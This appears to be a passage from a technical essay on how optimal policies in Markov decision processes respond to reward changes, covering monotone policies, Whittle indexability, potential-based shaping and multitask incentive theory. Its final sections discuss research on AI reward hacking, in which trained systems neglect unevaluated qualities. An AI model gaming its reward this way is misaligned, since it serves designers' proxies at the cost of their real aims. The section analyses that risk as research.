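The price θ affects the decision about a poor machine only through future rewards. The immediate gain from maintaining the machine is −2 at every price, and the agent begins to maintain it because a good machine becomes worth more tomorrow. A designer who looked only at the immediate reward would expect the price to have no effect on this decision.

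Expected maintenance in the second period also never falls as the price θ rises. Starting from a good machine, it is 0 at θ = 1 and 1 at both higher prices. Starting from a poor machine, it is 0 at the two lower prices and ½ at θ = 6, because maintaining the machine in the first period gives it an even chance of being good, and so worth maintaining again, in the second.

### The effect of the discount factor

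In the optimal stopping problem, greater patience never led to earlier stopping, whatever the stream of rewards. In an MDP, the effect of patience depends on where the actions lead. Under Light's assumptions, a higher action leads to higher states, which are worth more, so its future gain is never negative. Raising the discount factor puts more weight on that gain. It also changes the value function V, and Light uses value iteration to show that this change is at least as large in higher states as in lower ones.

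In the two-period example at θ = 4, a good machine is worth 6 in the last period. The gain from maintaining a poor machine in the first period is −2 + 3γ, where γ is the discount factor. This gain is −0.5 when γ = 0.5 and 0.7 when γ = 0.9, so only the more patient agent maintains the machine.

Whether the assumptions hold can depend on how the designer describes the action. Suppose an agent manages a stock of fish, s. If the action is the size of the catch, a higher action leads to lower stocks and the theorem does not apply. If the action a is instead the amount left in the water, the catch is s − a and the payoff is u(s − a), where u is increasing and concave. For a given a, a larger stock means a larger catch, which raises the payoff and, because u is concave, reduces the payoff lost by leaving one more fish. If the next stock depends only on the amount left, and rises with it, all the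 assumptions hold. The theorem then implies that a more patient agent leaves more fish at any given stock, and that the expected amount left is at least as high in every period. Its later catches may still be larger, because it has more fish to catch. Light uses a payoff of the same form for households that divide their wealth between consumption and saving.

Light also considers a monopolist whose customers compare its price with a reference price formed from past prices. A high price today reduces current sales but raises the reference price, which increases tomorrow's demand. Under suitable conditions on demand, a more patient firm charges more at any given reference price, and its expected later prices are also higher.

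This pricing model does not satisfy the general assumption about transitions. The next reference price is a weighted average of the current one and the price charged, and such additive dynamics violate increasing differences in the probabilities because the effect of the action can shrink as the state rises. In the simplest case, the next state is s + a. From state 0, raising the action from 0 to 1 raises the probability of reaching state 1 or higher from 0 to 1. From state 1, that probability is already 1, so the same change adds nothing.

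Light's proof for the pricing model relies on convexity instead. If V is convex, one more unit of the state is worth more when the state is already high, so V(s + a) has increasing differences in s and a. He uses a similar argument for a controlled random walk in which the reward is convex in the state. If the random shocks become more favourable in the sense of stochastic dominance, the agent's current and expected future actions rise.

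Krishnamurthy's tutorial gives an example from wireless communication in which a controller must send data packets within a limited number of time slots and incurs a penalty at the end for any that remain. The textbook conditions fail here, but if the penalty is convex in the number left over, transmitting still becomes more favorable as the number of waiting packets grows.

### Interval dominance in an MDP

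Krishnamurthy's paper on interval dominance weakens the textbook conditions in a different way. He keeps the first two conditions, so V still rises with the state, but replaces increasing differences with the multiplier test on neighbouring actions, using the state as the parameter. Both the rewards and the probability that the next state is at or above each threshold must pass this test. For any pair of states, the multipliers must be the same for rewards and transitions, so that the two parts can be added together. Q then passes the test as well, so the optimal policy rises with the state.

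One of his examples has four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Each step up in the action moves a probability of 0.1 from some lower state to state 4. The rewards, and the optimal actions found by solving the Bellman equation, are:

| state | action 1 | action 2 | action 3 | optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 22 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 22 | 23 | 20 | 2 |
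| 4 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 3 |

Action 3 earns 2 more than action 1 in state 2 but 2 less in state 3, so the rewards violate single crossing. They pass the weaker test with multipliers of 1/6 for the step from action 1 to action 2 and 1 for the step from action 2 to action 3.

A larger example has 201 states. The reward for action 1 is sigmoidal in the state, and the rewards for actions 2 and 3 are concave. A higher action makes the next state slightly worse on average up to state 50 and slightly better beyond that. Krishnamurthy plots Q with 100 periods to go and a discount factor of 0.9. The gain from action 3 over action 1 crosses zero three times, which violates single crossing and hence supermodularity. He finds that the policy is still monotone because the agent can choose action 2 in the states where actions 1 and 3 keep changing rank.

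Krishnamurthy bases this example on a simpler condition. For each pair of neighbouring actions, there is a switching state below which the higher action gives a lower reward and a worse distribution of next states, and above which it gives a higher reward and a better distribution. This condition is not quite sufficient as he states it, because the switching states must also stay the same or rise from each pair of actions to the next.

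Suppose that neither the state nor the action affects the next state, and that the rewards for the three actions are (−1, −2, −2), (0, −1, 1), (5, 0, 2) and (6, 6, 6) in states 1 to 4. Every reward rises with the state. Action 2 is never better than action 1 and equals it only in state 4. Action 3 is never worse than action 2 and equals it in state 1. So both of these pairs have a switching state, but the one for actions 2 and 3 comes first. The optimal action falls from 3 in state 2 to 1 in state 3.

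The condition is easy to interpret when the switching states come in order. Krishnamurthy applies it to an investor who chooses among managers ranked from cautious to aggressive. An aggressive manager does worse than a cautious one when the investment is below a reference level and better when it is above. Every pair of managers has the same switching state, so the investor hires the most cautious manager below the reference level and the most aggressive one above it.

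All of these results concern how the optimal action varies with the state, so they do not imply that it rises when the designer changes the reward. In Krishnamurthy's proof, value iteration only has to keep V increasing in the state, and he applies the interval dominance test once, at the end. For a reward parameter, value iteration would have to preserve a relation between the state and the parameter through every round of adding and maximising. In Light's theorem that relation is increasing differences, which both operations preserve under his assumptions. Interval dominance is not preserved by addition in general, so it cannot simply replace increasing differences in his proof.

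### When sums and averages preserve single crossing

When two gains each satisfy single crossing as θ rises, their sum can satisfy it too. Quah and Strulovici (2012), in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, give the exact condition, called signed-ratio monotonicity. Wherever one gain is positive and the other negative, the size of the negative one relative to the positive one must not grow with θ. Every sum of the two with positive weights satisfies single crossing if and only if this condition holds.

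In the opening example, today's gain falls from 5 to 1 while the future loss stays at 2. The ratio of loss to gain rises from 0.4 to 2, so the condition fails. If the future loss shrank from 2 to 0.2, the ratio would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. The sum would then fall from 3 to 0.8, and no larger weight on the future could make it positive in the first case and negative in the second. The condition holds trivially when the immediate and future gains always have the same sign. In Krishnamurthy's switching-state condition, for example, the immediate and future effects of each step up in the action change sign at the same state.

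In an MDP the discount factor fixes the weight on the future, so only one of these sums matters. An agent's choice may therefore move in the predicted direction even if the condition fails, although the direction could reverse at another discount factor. The larger practical difficulty is that the future gain in the condition depends on V, so checking the condition may require solving the MDP first.

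The same condition applies to averages over uncertain outcomes. *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property* uses it to find when a risk-averse monopolist with uncertain demand will produce more after its marginal cost falls. The firm maximises its average utility over levels of demand, much as Q averages V over possible next states. Every weighted average of a family of single-crossing functions is single-crossing if and only if the family satisfies signed-ratio monotonicity. *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) closely relates this condition to a standard definition of one person being less risk-averse than another.

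Interval dominance is often easy to establish in a one-off decision when the payoff has a single peak. Averaging can also remove this property, because an average of single-peaked functions can have several peaks. So Q may have several peaks even if, for every possible outcome, the payoff has a single peak as the action varies. Choi and Smith (2017) show that the average keeps a single peak if the rising part of each function is more risk-averse than the falling part of any of them.

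A guarantee that covers all possible transition probabilities would require single crossing for every pair of lotteries over next states. With two states this requirement is mild. The future gain is always a multiple of the gap V(good, θ) − V(poor, θ), so it is enough that this gap changes sign at most once.

With three states there are two gaps, one between the first and second states and one between the second and third. A pair of lotteries can combine these gaps with any weights, positive or negative, and every such combination must change sign at most once. With four or more states, the characterisation by Kartik and colleagues implies that all the gaps must be combinations of the same two functions of θ. Quadratic loss has this form, but there is no general reason for an optimal value function to have it. Light and Krishnamurthy avoid the problem by restricting the transition probabilities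 as well as the rewards.

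## What rises in every decision process when a feature is rewarded more

In any MDP, if a designer increases the reward for some feature of the agent's behaviour, the expected discounted total of that feature over the whole run does not fall. This prediction needs no assumptions about the rewards or the transition probabilities, while Light's theorem about reward parameters needs assumptions about both. It is weaker than Light's theorem because it covers only the total response, not the response at each state.

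### Adding two inequalities

Let r₁ be the reward function before a change and r₂ the one after it, and let m₁ and m₂ be the occupancy measures of policies that are optimal for each. Write r·m for the sum of reward times occupancy, which is a policy's expected discounted reward. Since m₁ is optimal for r₁ and m₂ is optimal for r₂,

r₁·m₁ ≥ r₁·m₂ and r₂·m₂ ≥ r₂·m₁.

Adding the two inequalities and collecting terms gives

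(r₂ − r₁)·(m₂ − m₁) ≥ 0.

Now suppose the change is a larger bonus. A feature f(s, a) is any number attached to each state-action pair, such as the units of effort, or 1 when the machine is good and 0 when it is poor. If the designer pays b per unit of the feature, raising b from b₁ to b₂ changes the reward by (b₂ − b₁)f. Write F = f·m for the expected discounted amount of the feature. The inequality becomes

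(b₂ − b₁)(F₂ − F₁) ≥ 0,

so F₂ is at least as large as F₁. A penalty is a negative bonus, so raising a penalty never increases the total of the penalised feature.

The proof needs no order on states or actions because it treats the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. If the payoff from such a decision includes t times the action, the chosen action rises with t, whatever the rest of the payoff. Here the total F takes the place of the action, and the rest of the payoff is the most original reward the agent can collect while producing that total. Economists use the same argument to show that a price-taking firm never supplies less of a good when its price rises.

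The result holds even when several policies are optimal, because the two inequalities hold for every choice of optimal policies. In Amir and Rietzke's terms, the set of optimal totals at b₁ is completely lower than the set at b₂. If the total stays the same, both inequalities become equalities, so the old policy is still optimal under the new reward.

The argument requires the starting state, discount factor, transition probabilities and permitted actions to stay the same, and both policies to be optimal. If each policy falls short of the optimum by up to ε, the total can fall by as much as 2ε/(b₂ − b₁), so the guarantee is weak when the change in the bonus is small.

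The guarantee covers only the feature whose reward changes. In the earlier maintenance case, total effort could fall because the higher profit rewarded time with a good machine rather than effort. If the designer raises two bonuses by the same amount, the sum of the two features cannot fall, but one of them might.

### The optimal value is convex in the bonus

The same result appears on a graph of value against b. A fixed policy earns R + bF, where R is its total from the original reward, so its graph is a straight line with slope F. The optimal value at each b is the height of the highest line. The maximum of a set of straight lines is a convex function, so its slope never falls as b rises. That slope is the F of the optimal policy, so F never falls either. Where the highest line changes, the optimal value has a kink and more than one policy is optimal.

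Liu, Weber and colleagues (2021) derive this shape in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Restless Bandits with Imperfect Observations* by working backwards from the last period. In their model, an agent with error-prone sensors chooses which of several processes to observe. The optimal value is convex and piecewise linear for any finite number of periods.

The two optimality inequalities also limit what the designer gives up. Taken separately, they imply

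b₁(F₂ − F₁) ≤ R₁ − R₂ ≤ b₂(F₂ − F₁).

A designer who adds a bonus of b where there was none therefore loses at most b of the original reward for each extra unit of the feature.

### The action in one state can reverse

Suppose an agent in state s can act or wait. Acting earns 5 + b and ends the run. Waiting earns 0 and leads to two more steps. In each of these steps, acting earns b and waiting earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

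If b is positive, an agent that waits in s will act in both later steps and collect (0.9 + 0.81)b = 1.71b. If b is negative, it will keep waiting and collect nothing. The table compares the two choices.

| b | value of acting in s | value of waiting in s | choice in s | discounted uses of "act" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −1 | 0 | wait | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | act | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.55 | act | 1 |
| 10 | 15 | 17.1 | wait | 1.71 |

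The agent waits when b is below −5 and acts when b is between −5 and about 7.04. Above that it waits again, giving up one use of "act" now to have two later. The upper switch comes where 5 + b = 1.71b. As b increases, the discounted number of uses rises from 0 to 1 to 1.71, as the inequality requires.

The monotone-policy theorem for reward parameters does not apply here, because it requires a higher action to lead to higher states. The bonus rewards acting, so "act" is the higher action. A larger b raises the value of the later steps but not the value of having finished, so the later steps must rank above the end of the run. But acting in s leads to the end, while waiting leads to the later steps. Calling "wait" the higher action would not help, since the immediate gain from choosing it over "act" falls as b rises. The example also breaks some of the theorem's other conditions on transitions,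 but the reversal occurs because the higher action leads to a lower state.

We can measure the effect in any state of any MDP with two actions. Let F(s′) be the expected discounted number of future uses of "act" under the optimal policy from state s′. As b rises, the gain from acting over waiting in state s changes at the rate

1 + γ[average F(s′) after acting − average F(s′) after waiting].

The 1 is today's use of "act". In the example, once b is positive, the rate is 1 + 0.9 × (0 − 1.9) = −0.71. A larger bonus makes acting less attractive in a state only if acting there reduces the discounted total of later uses by more than one.

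### Indexability

Operations researchers have studied this kind of reversal since Peter Whittle's *Restless Bandits* (1988). In Whittle's problem, a planner has N projects, called arms, and can work on only M of them in each period. Each arm is an MDP with two actions, active and passive. The arms are "restless" because their states can change even when the planner leaves them alone. Finding the best plan is intractable in general, even if every transition is deterministic, according to Niño-Mora's 2023 review, *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*.

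Whittle relaxed the problem by requiring M arms to be active only on average. He could then replace that requirement with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a subsidy for each period an arm is passive, and solve the problem for each arm separately. (A limit on expected cost can be handled with a multiplier in the same way.) Because the subsidy rewards being passive, each arm's discounted passive time never falls as the subsidy rises.

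Indexability is the stronger property that, as the subsidy rises, the set of states where passivity is optimal only grows, from no states to all of them. Each state then has a single subsidy, called its Whittle index, at which the agent switches from active to passive. If a state could leave the passive set and come back, it would have several switching points and no clear priority. Whittle proposed that the planner activate the M arms with the highest indices. Under some technical conditions this rule becomes nearly optimal as the number of arms grows, though it is not optimal in general.

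Indexability amounts to single crossing of Q in each state, with passive as the higher action and the subsidy as the parameter. Definitions differ in how they treat ties. Mittal, Meshram and colleagues (2023), in *Indexability of Finite State Restless Multi-Armed Bandit and Rollout Policy*, count a state as passive if the passive action is at least as good as the active one. Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2022), in *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time*, compare every optimal policy at one subsidy with every optimal policy at a higher one. Under their definition, an arm is not indexable if both actions stay tied in some state over a range of subsidies, because that state would have no unique index.

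### A three-state arm that is not indexable

In 2007, Niño-Mora published a non-indexable arm with three states. Mittal and colleagues solve it at a range of subsidies, with a discount factor of 0.9. The last two columns give the probabilities of moving to states 1, 2 and 3.

| state | passive reward | active reward | next state if passive | next state if active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.458 | 0.9631 | 0.1902, 0.4156, 0.3942 | 0.7796, 0.0903, 0.1301 |
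| 2 | 0.5308 | 0.7963 | 0.5676, 0.4191, 0.0133 | 0.1903, 0.1863, 0.6234 |
| 3 | 0.6873 | 0.1057 | 0.0191, 0.1097, 0.8712 | 0.2901, 0.3901, 0.3198 |

The next table shows the passive sets that Mittal and colleagues find and the discounted passive time these sets imply for an arm starting in state 2.

| subsidy | passive states | discounted passive time from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | none | 0 |
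| −0.2 | 2 | 2.97 |
| −0.1 to 0.2 | 2 and 3 | 5.32 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 3 | 6.32 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 3 | 7.68 |
| 0.6 | 1, 2 and 3 | 10 |

State 2 joins the passive set, leaves it at a subsidy of about 0.21, and returns at a subsidy between 0.5 and 0.6. When it leaves, the passive time starting from state 2 rises from 5.32 to 6.32. The reason is the same as in the act-or-wait example. With probability 0.62, an active arm in state 2 moves to state 3, where the agent is passive and the arm usually stays. A passive arm in state 2 is most likely to move to state 1, where the agent prefers to be active until the subsidy is much higher. So one active period in state 2 can move the arm to a state where the agent can collect the subsidy for a long time.

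Gast and colleagues give another three-state example, in which the agent maximises its average reward per period and each active period reduces its reward by a charge. At a charge of 0.6 the optimal policy is active only in state 1, and at 0.7 only in state 3. The higher charge makes the agent become active in state 3, but the overall share of active periods still falls, from about 47% to 30%. The occupancy inequality also holds here, with long-run frequencies in place of discounted ones.

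### Conditions that guarantee indexability

Whittle wanted simple sufficient conditions for indexability but wrote that "at the moment, none are known". Several now exist, and the simplest follow from the rate formula. With "passive" in place of "act", F(s′) is the discounted passive time from s′, which lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Let d be the amount of probability that has to move to turn one action's distribution over next states into the other's. The rate cannot be lower than 1 − γd/(1 − γ), so it is never negative if

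d ≤ (1 − γ)/γ in every state.

*Conditions for indexability of restless bandits and an O(K^3) algorithm* (Akbarzadeh and Mahajan, 2020) proves that this condition is sufficient. The condition is strict at a discount factor of 0.9, where the choice of action may shift at most 0.11 of the probability. In state 2 of the arm above, the choice shifts 0.61. But d can never exceed 1, so the condition always holds when the discount factor is below 0.5. An agent this impatient never gives up one passive period now to get more of them later. *Relaxed Indexability and Index Policy for Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (Liu, 2021) proves indexability for discount factors up to 0.5 in a model where the agent sees only the states of the arms it selects.

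Two other conditions work at any discount factor:

- **Activation restarts the arm.** Akbarzadeh and Mahajan show that an arm is indexable if the distribution of next states after activation is the same from every state, as when activation means replacing a worn machine. Being passive then only delays the restart, and the agent collects the subsidy while it waits.
- **Passive arms stay frozen.** This is the classical bandit problem. An agent that finds it optimal to be passive will remain so for ever, which gives the largest possible passive time, so a higher subsidy can never make it switch back.

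Both conditions and the bound on d guarantee the direction of the response at each state by limiting how today's action can affect future passive time, but none of them ranks the states.

Most applied work instead follows a series of steps that Niño-Mora describes. Researchers show that the optimal policy is a threshold in the state for every subsidy, find the threshold as a function of the subsidy, and check that it moves in one direction. He adds that they often assume the first step instead of proving it. Mate, Biswas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for Finite Horizon and Streaming Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, use thresholds in a model of health workers who can contact only a few patients each day. Each arm is a patient who either follows a treatment programme or does not, and the worker learns which only by contacting the patient. Mate and colleagues show that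 if threshold policies are optimal when the programme runs for ever, the problem remains indexable when patients join and leave.

Mittal and colleagues claim that the textbook conditions for a policy that rises with the state also imply indexability. Their argument is incomplete. They note that the values of both actions rise with the subsidy and conclude that the gap between those values moves in one direction. In the act-or-wait example, both values also rise with b, but the gap changes sign twice.

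Niño-Mora's own conditions apply to general arms. The modeller guesses a family of policies that might be optimal, and checks that being active now instead of passive always increases total discounted activity, whichever of these policies the agent follows afterwards. An algorithm then computes the indices one at a time. If the algorithm produces them in a consistent order, the arm is indexable and the guess was right.

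Conditions that keep the rate nonnegative amount to increasing differences between passivity and the subsidy, which is more than indexability requires. Gast and colleagues give an indexable arm that violates Niño-Mora's conditions because the advantage of being active does not always fall as the charge for activity rises.

They therefore test for indexability directly. Their algorithm starts with a charge so low that the agent is active in every state, then raises the charge and removes states from the active set one by one. If being active becomes optimal again in a state already removed, the arm is not indexable. The test takes less than a second for 1,000 states. Mittal and colleagues instead solve the arm's decision problem at a grid of subsidies, which is simpler but could miss a reversal between two grid points.

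### How often random arms fail

Gast and colleagues also generated 100,000 random arms of each size and type and counted how many were indexable under the average-reward criterion. In one step, the state can move anywhere in dense arms, and at most three, two or one places up or down in the other types.

| number of states | dense | up to three places | up to two places | one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
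| 3 | 99,883 | – | – | 98,731 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 98,914 | 90,377 | 54,129 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 32,069 | 9,332 | 1,823 |

Almost all the dense arms are indexable, but more than 98% of the 50-state arms whose state moves one place at a time are not indexable. A likely reason is that in a large dense arm, either action can lead almost anywhere, so today's choice has little effect on future passive time. The effect lasts longer when the state can move only one place at a time. Many real problems have this local structure, and Gast and colleagues point out that queues are often modelled this way.

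These shares do not show how often a designer's problem will fail, because real rewards and transitions are not random. A queue's costs, for instance, usually rise with its length, while the random arms have no such pattern. Mittal and colleagues conclude from their examples that failures are rare in practice, and that an arm is indexable whenever both actions' rewards rise with the state. But the second non-indexable arm above contradicts this rule. Its passive reward is zero in every state, so neither action's reward falls when the states are listed in increasing order of active reward. Rewards alone do not determine whether an arm is indexable, because the reversal depends on where the actions lead.

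### A reward change with no response

Some changes to the reward leave the optimal policy exactly as it was. The best-known is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Designers use it to give an agent more frequent feedback during training. They choose a function ψ(s), the potential, which expresses how promising each state is, and add

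γψ(s′) − ψ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it leaves one.

Over a whole run, these payments cancel. The payment at step t adds γ^(t+1)ψ(s_{t+1}), and the payment at the next step subtracts the same amount. If ψ is bounded, all that remains is −ψ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so (r₂ − r₁)·m is the same for every occupancy measure m, and

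(r₂ − r₁)·(m₂ − m₁) = 0.

The occupancy inequality holds with equality for any two policies. The response at each state is also zero, because the new Q(s, a) equals the old one minus ψ(s). Since ψ(s) does not depend on the action, every comparison between actions in a state stays the same.

In the original machine example, let the potential be 4 for a good machine and 0 for a poor one. With γ = ½, the agent receives 2 whenever the next state is good and loses 4 whenever the current state is good. A unit of effort raises the chance of a good machine by ½, so it brings an extra 1 today. But the deduction of 4 cancels the advantage of having a good machine tomorrow, so the future gain from that unit falls from 1 to 0. At θ = 0.5 the optimal effort is still 1. If the designer kept the 2 but dropped the deduction, the 2 would be an ordinary bonus for reaching a good state. The second unit of effort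 would then be worth 2.5 against a cost of 2, so the agent would raise its effort to 2 and reach a good state more often.

Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse, that every added reward without this form changes the optimal policy in some MDP. A designer who knows nothing about the transitions or the original reward can therefore rely only on potential-based additions to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

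The cancellation can fail if the run ends, because the last state's potential remains in the sum. Suppose the end of the run in the act-or-wait problem has a potential of 10. Acting in s ends the run after one step and adds 0.9 × 10 = 9, while waiting ends it after three steps and adds only 7.29. At b = 8 the agent would otherwise wait, because waiting is worth 13.68 and acting 13. The leftover potential raises these totals to 20.97 and 22, so the agent acts instead. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the run prevents this.

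## Actions with several components: complements and substitutes

An agent usually chooses several things at once. For example, a language model answering a question chooses how much effort to put into getting the answer right and how much to put into presenting it clearly. If the designer raises the reward for correctness, the occupancy inequality guarantees that total correctness does not fall, but presentation may get better or worse, depending on how the two kinds of effort interact in the agent's payoff.

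### One payoff, two directions

Let x be effort on correctness and y effort on presentation, and let the agent's payoff be

px + 4y − x² − y² − kxy.

The designer pays p per unit of x and 4 per unit of y, and the remaining terms are the agent's costs. Each extra unit of x changes the marginal payoff from y by −k. The two efforts are therefore substitutes if k is positive and complements if k is negative. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

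x = (2p − 4k)/(4 − k²) and y = (8 − kp)/(4 − k²).

| k | optimum at p = 4 | optimum at p = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (substitutes) | x = 1.33, y = 1.33 | x = 2, y = 1 |
| 0 (no interaction) | x = 2, y = 2 | x = 2.5, y = 2 |
| −1 (complements) | x = 4, y = 4 | x = 4.67, y = 4.33 |

Effort on correctness, x, rises in every row, as it must when p multiplies x alone. Effort on presentation, y, falls when the efforts are substitutes and rises when they are complements. Either change in y makes x more attractive, so x rises by 0.67 in those two rows, compared with 0.5 when there is no interaction.

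One pair of efforts counts as higher than another if neither component is lower. A higher pair contains at least as much x, so the payoff has increasing differences between the action and p in every row. This condition would be enough for the optimum to rise if the action were a single ordered variable. But Topkis's proof requires one of the two optimal actions to be higher than the other, and neither (1.33, 1.33) nor (2, 1) is. Increasing differences only restricts comparisons in which one pair is higher, so it does not restrict how the agent ranks these two.

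### Lattices and quasi-supermodularity

We can compare two unordered actions a and b using their join and meet. The join, a ∨ b, takes the larger value of each component, and the meet, a ∧ b, takes the smaller. For the pairs above, the join is (2, 1.33) and the meet is (1.33, 1). A set of vectors that contains the join and meet of any two of its members is a lattice under this order.

A function f is supermodular if

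f(a ∨ b) + f(a ∧ b) ≥ f(a) + f(b)

for every a and b. For a smooth function, this means that no cross-derivative between two components is negative. In the example that derivative is −k.

Quasi-supermodularity restricts only the signs of the gains:

f(a) ≥ f(a ∧ b) implies f(a ∨ b) ≥ f(b),

and the same holds with strict inequalities. Moving from a ∧ b to a raises some components, and moving from b to a ∨ b raises the same components by the same amounts while the others are higher. So if the increase pays in the first case, it must also pay in the second. With k = 1 this fails. Raising y from 1 to 1.33 gains 0.11 when x is 1.33 but loses 0.11 when x is 2.

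With this condition, the proof for a single action extends to vectors. Let a be optimal at t and b be optimal at a higher value t′. Since a is optimal, f(a, t) ≥ f(a ∧ b, t). Quasi-supermodularity then gives f(a ∨ b, t) ≥ f(b, t), and single crossing gives f(a ∨ b, t′) ≥ f(b, t′). So a ∨ b is also optimal at t′. If each problem has only one solution, b must equal a ∨ b, so no component is lower in b than in a. By the same argument, the strict versions of the two conditions imply that a ∧ b is optimal at t.

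Milgrom and Shannon prove that the two conditions are also necessary for the optimum to rise with both the parameter and the set of permitted actions. For vectors, the strong set order uses the join and meet instead of the larger and smaller element.

Like single crossing, quasi-supermodularity depends only on how the agent ranks its actions. For two efforts x and y, the benefit √(x + y) has a negative cross-derivative, but it is quasi-supermodular because it ranks pairs by their sum. A designer who looks only at benefits can be misled, because subtracting the cost x² + y² changes the ranking and makes the efforts substitutes.

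Two substitutes are still predictable, because we can reverse the order on one of them. With k = 1, the payoff is supermodular in x and −y, so a higher p raises x and lowers y. Reversal may not work with three components. Take the payoff

px + 6y + 4z − x² − y² − z² − xy − yz.

When p rises from 4 to 5, x rises from 1 to 1.75 and y falls from 2 to 1.5. But z, which is a substitute only for y, rises from 1 to 1.25. If we subtracted a further 0.2xz, every pair would be substitutes, and reversing components could not turn all the pairs into complements, but z would still rise. So a reward for one quality can raise another even when the two are not complements, because it can lower a third quality that is a substitute for both.

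### The multitask argument

Economists studied this problem in employment before it arose in machine learning. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask why so many contracts pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist. Their argument has these premises:

1. An agent divides effort between tasks, at a private cost C(t₁, t₂) that is strictly convex. The benefit B(t₁, t₂) goes to the principal, who employs the agent.
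2. The principal observes only noisy signals of effort, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate αᵢ per unit of each signal. The agent dislikes risk, so it demands compensation for pay that depends on noise.
3. The principal cannot measure the second task at all, so α₂ is zero.
4. The agent does some of the second task anyway, since people do not dislike all work.
5. The tasks are substitutes in the agent's cost: effort on one raises the marginal cost of the other, so the cross-derivative C₁₂ is positive.

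The agent works on each task until its marginal cost equals the rate of pay. If α₁ rises, effort moves towards the first task, and each extra unit of it displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of the second. An extra unit of the measured task is therefore worth only B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ to the principal, where B₁ and B₂ are the marginal benefits of the two tasks. The best rate of pay is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)],

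where r is the agent's aversion to risk and σ² is the noise in the signal.

In the two-component example, C₁₂/C₂₂ equals k/2. If k = 1 and the designer cannot measure presentation but values it more than twice as much as correctness, the best rate for correctness is negative. If k = −1, an extra unit of correctness raises presentation by half a unit, so if noise is not a concern, the best rate for correctness is higher than the value of correctness alone. The argument against strong incentives therefore depends on the fifth premise.

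The formula depends only on the interaction in the agent's cost. A designer may value a correct answer more when it is also clear, which makes the two qualities complements in B. The agent's efforts can still be substitutes, in which case rewarding correctness would reduce clarity.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the argument to a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes, and the job is worthless without care. The contractor's cost depends only on total effort, so any bonus for finishing on time draws all the effort away from care. Under a fixed wage, the contractor is indifferent between the tasks and willing to follow the homeowner's wishes, so a fixed wage is best even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. When tasks can be separated, the principal can also give the measured and unmeasured ones to different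 people.

### A shared resource

Components can also be substitutes because they draw on the same limited resource. Spending more on one can leave less for the other, even if neither affects the payoff from the other. A budget x + y ≤ B permits (B, 0) and (0, B) but not their join (B, B), so the permitted set is not a lattice.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) uses a constraint of this kind to study incomplete rewards. A designer cares about several attributes, but the proxy reward includes only some of them. In the paper's example, the designer of a recommendation system values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best choice sets each attribute to 5, for a total value of 20. If the system maximises only ad revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute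 can be negative, it sets those two to 7.07 and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1.

One theorem proves that if optimisation settles on a state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because any amount above that would use up room that the system could give to a rewarded attribute. A second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the designer's utility below any chosen level.

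These theorems assume that utility rises with every attribute, that every attribute uses some of the shared resource, and that the system's proxy reward converges to its highest attainable value. The second theorem also requires that the feasible states above any given utility form a bounded set, and that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The resource assumption rules out attributes that make each other easier to improve, as when clearer reasoning improves both an answer and its explanation. The theorems also apply only to the end of optimisation, since rewarded and omitted attributes can rise together while some of the resource is still unused.

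Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask argument to AI systems trained with a reward model, a program that scores outputs. They replace the agent's cost with a fixed budget of effort. Effort eᵢ on quality i produces g(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The designer's true weight on the quality is wᵢ, and the agent's weight is

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers the quality, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

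Here rᵢ is the weight in the reward, and λ is the degree to which the agent follows the reward instead of the designer's aims. Their main result is that every unevaluated quality receives less effort than in the designer's ideal allocation. This follows from the assumptions because unevaluated qualities have the lowest ratio of the agent's weight to the true weight, and under the budget, effort moves towards qualities with higher ratios.

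Wang and Huang call this ratio the distortion index and suggest computing it before deployment. When every quality has the same production function, whether a quality receives too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others. Wang and Huang are therefore wrong to claim that, in this case, an evaluated quality receives too little effort whenever its index is below 1. Suppose two qualities each have a true weight of 1, only the first is evaluated, r₁ and λ are both 0.5, and g is the square root. The first quality's index is 0.75, but its share of effort rises from the ideal 50% to 69% because the second quality's index is only 0.5.

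They also argue that distortion must grow as an agent gains tools, because the number of qualities to check grows faster than the evaluation can. Their model does not imply this either. If r₁ = 1 and the other assumptions stay the same, adding unevaluated qualities with true weights of 1 reduces the share of the ideal value that the designer loses to distortion. The loss is 5% with two qualities and 0.5% with 100, because the single evaluated quality takes a smaller share of the effort as qualities are added.

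The theorem is also hard to apply to trained systems because it compares the agent's allocation with an ideal one under the same budget. Developers usually compare a model before and after training, and training can increase the budget by making the model more capable. Suppose a model starts with a budget of 1 divided equally, so that both qualities are 0.71. If training quadruples the budget and puts 80% of it into the evaluated quality, the qualities become 1.79 and 0.89. Both have risen, although the unevaluated quality gets a smaller share of the budget than it should.

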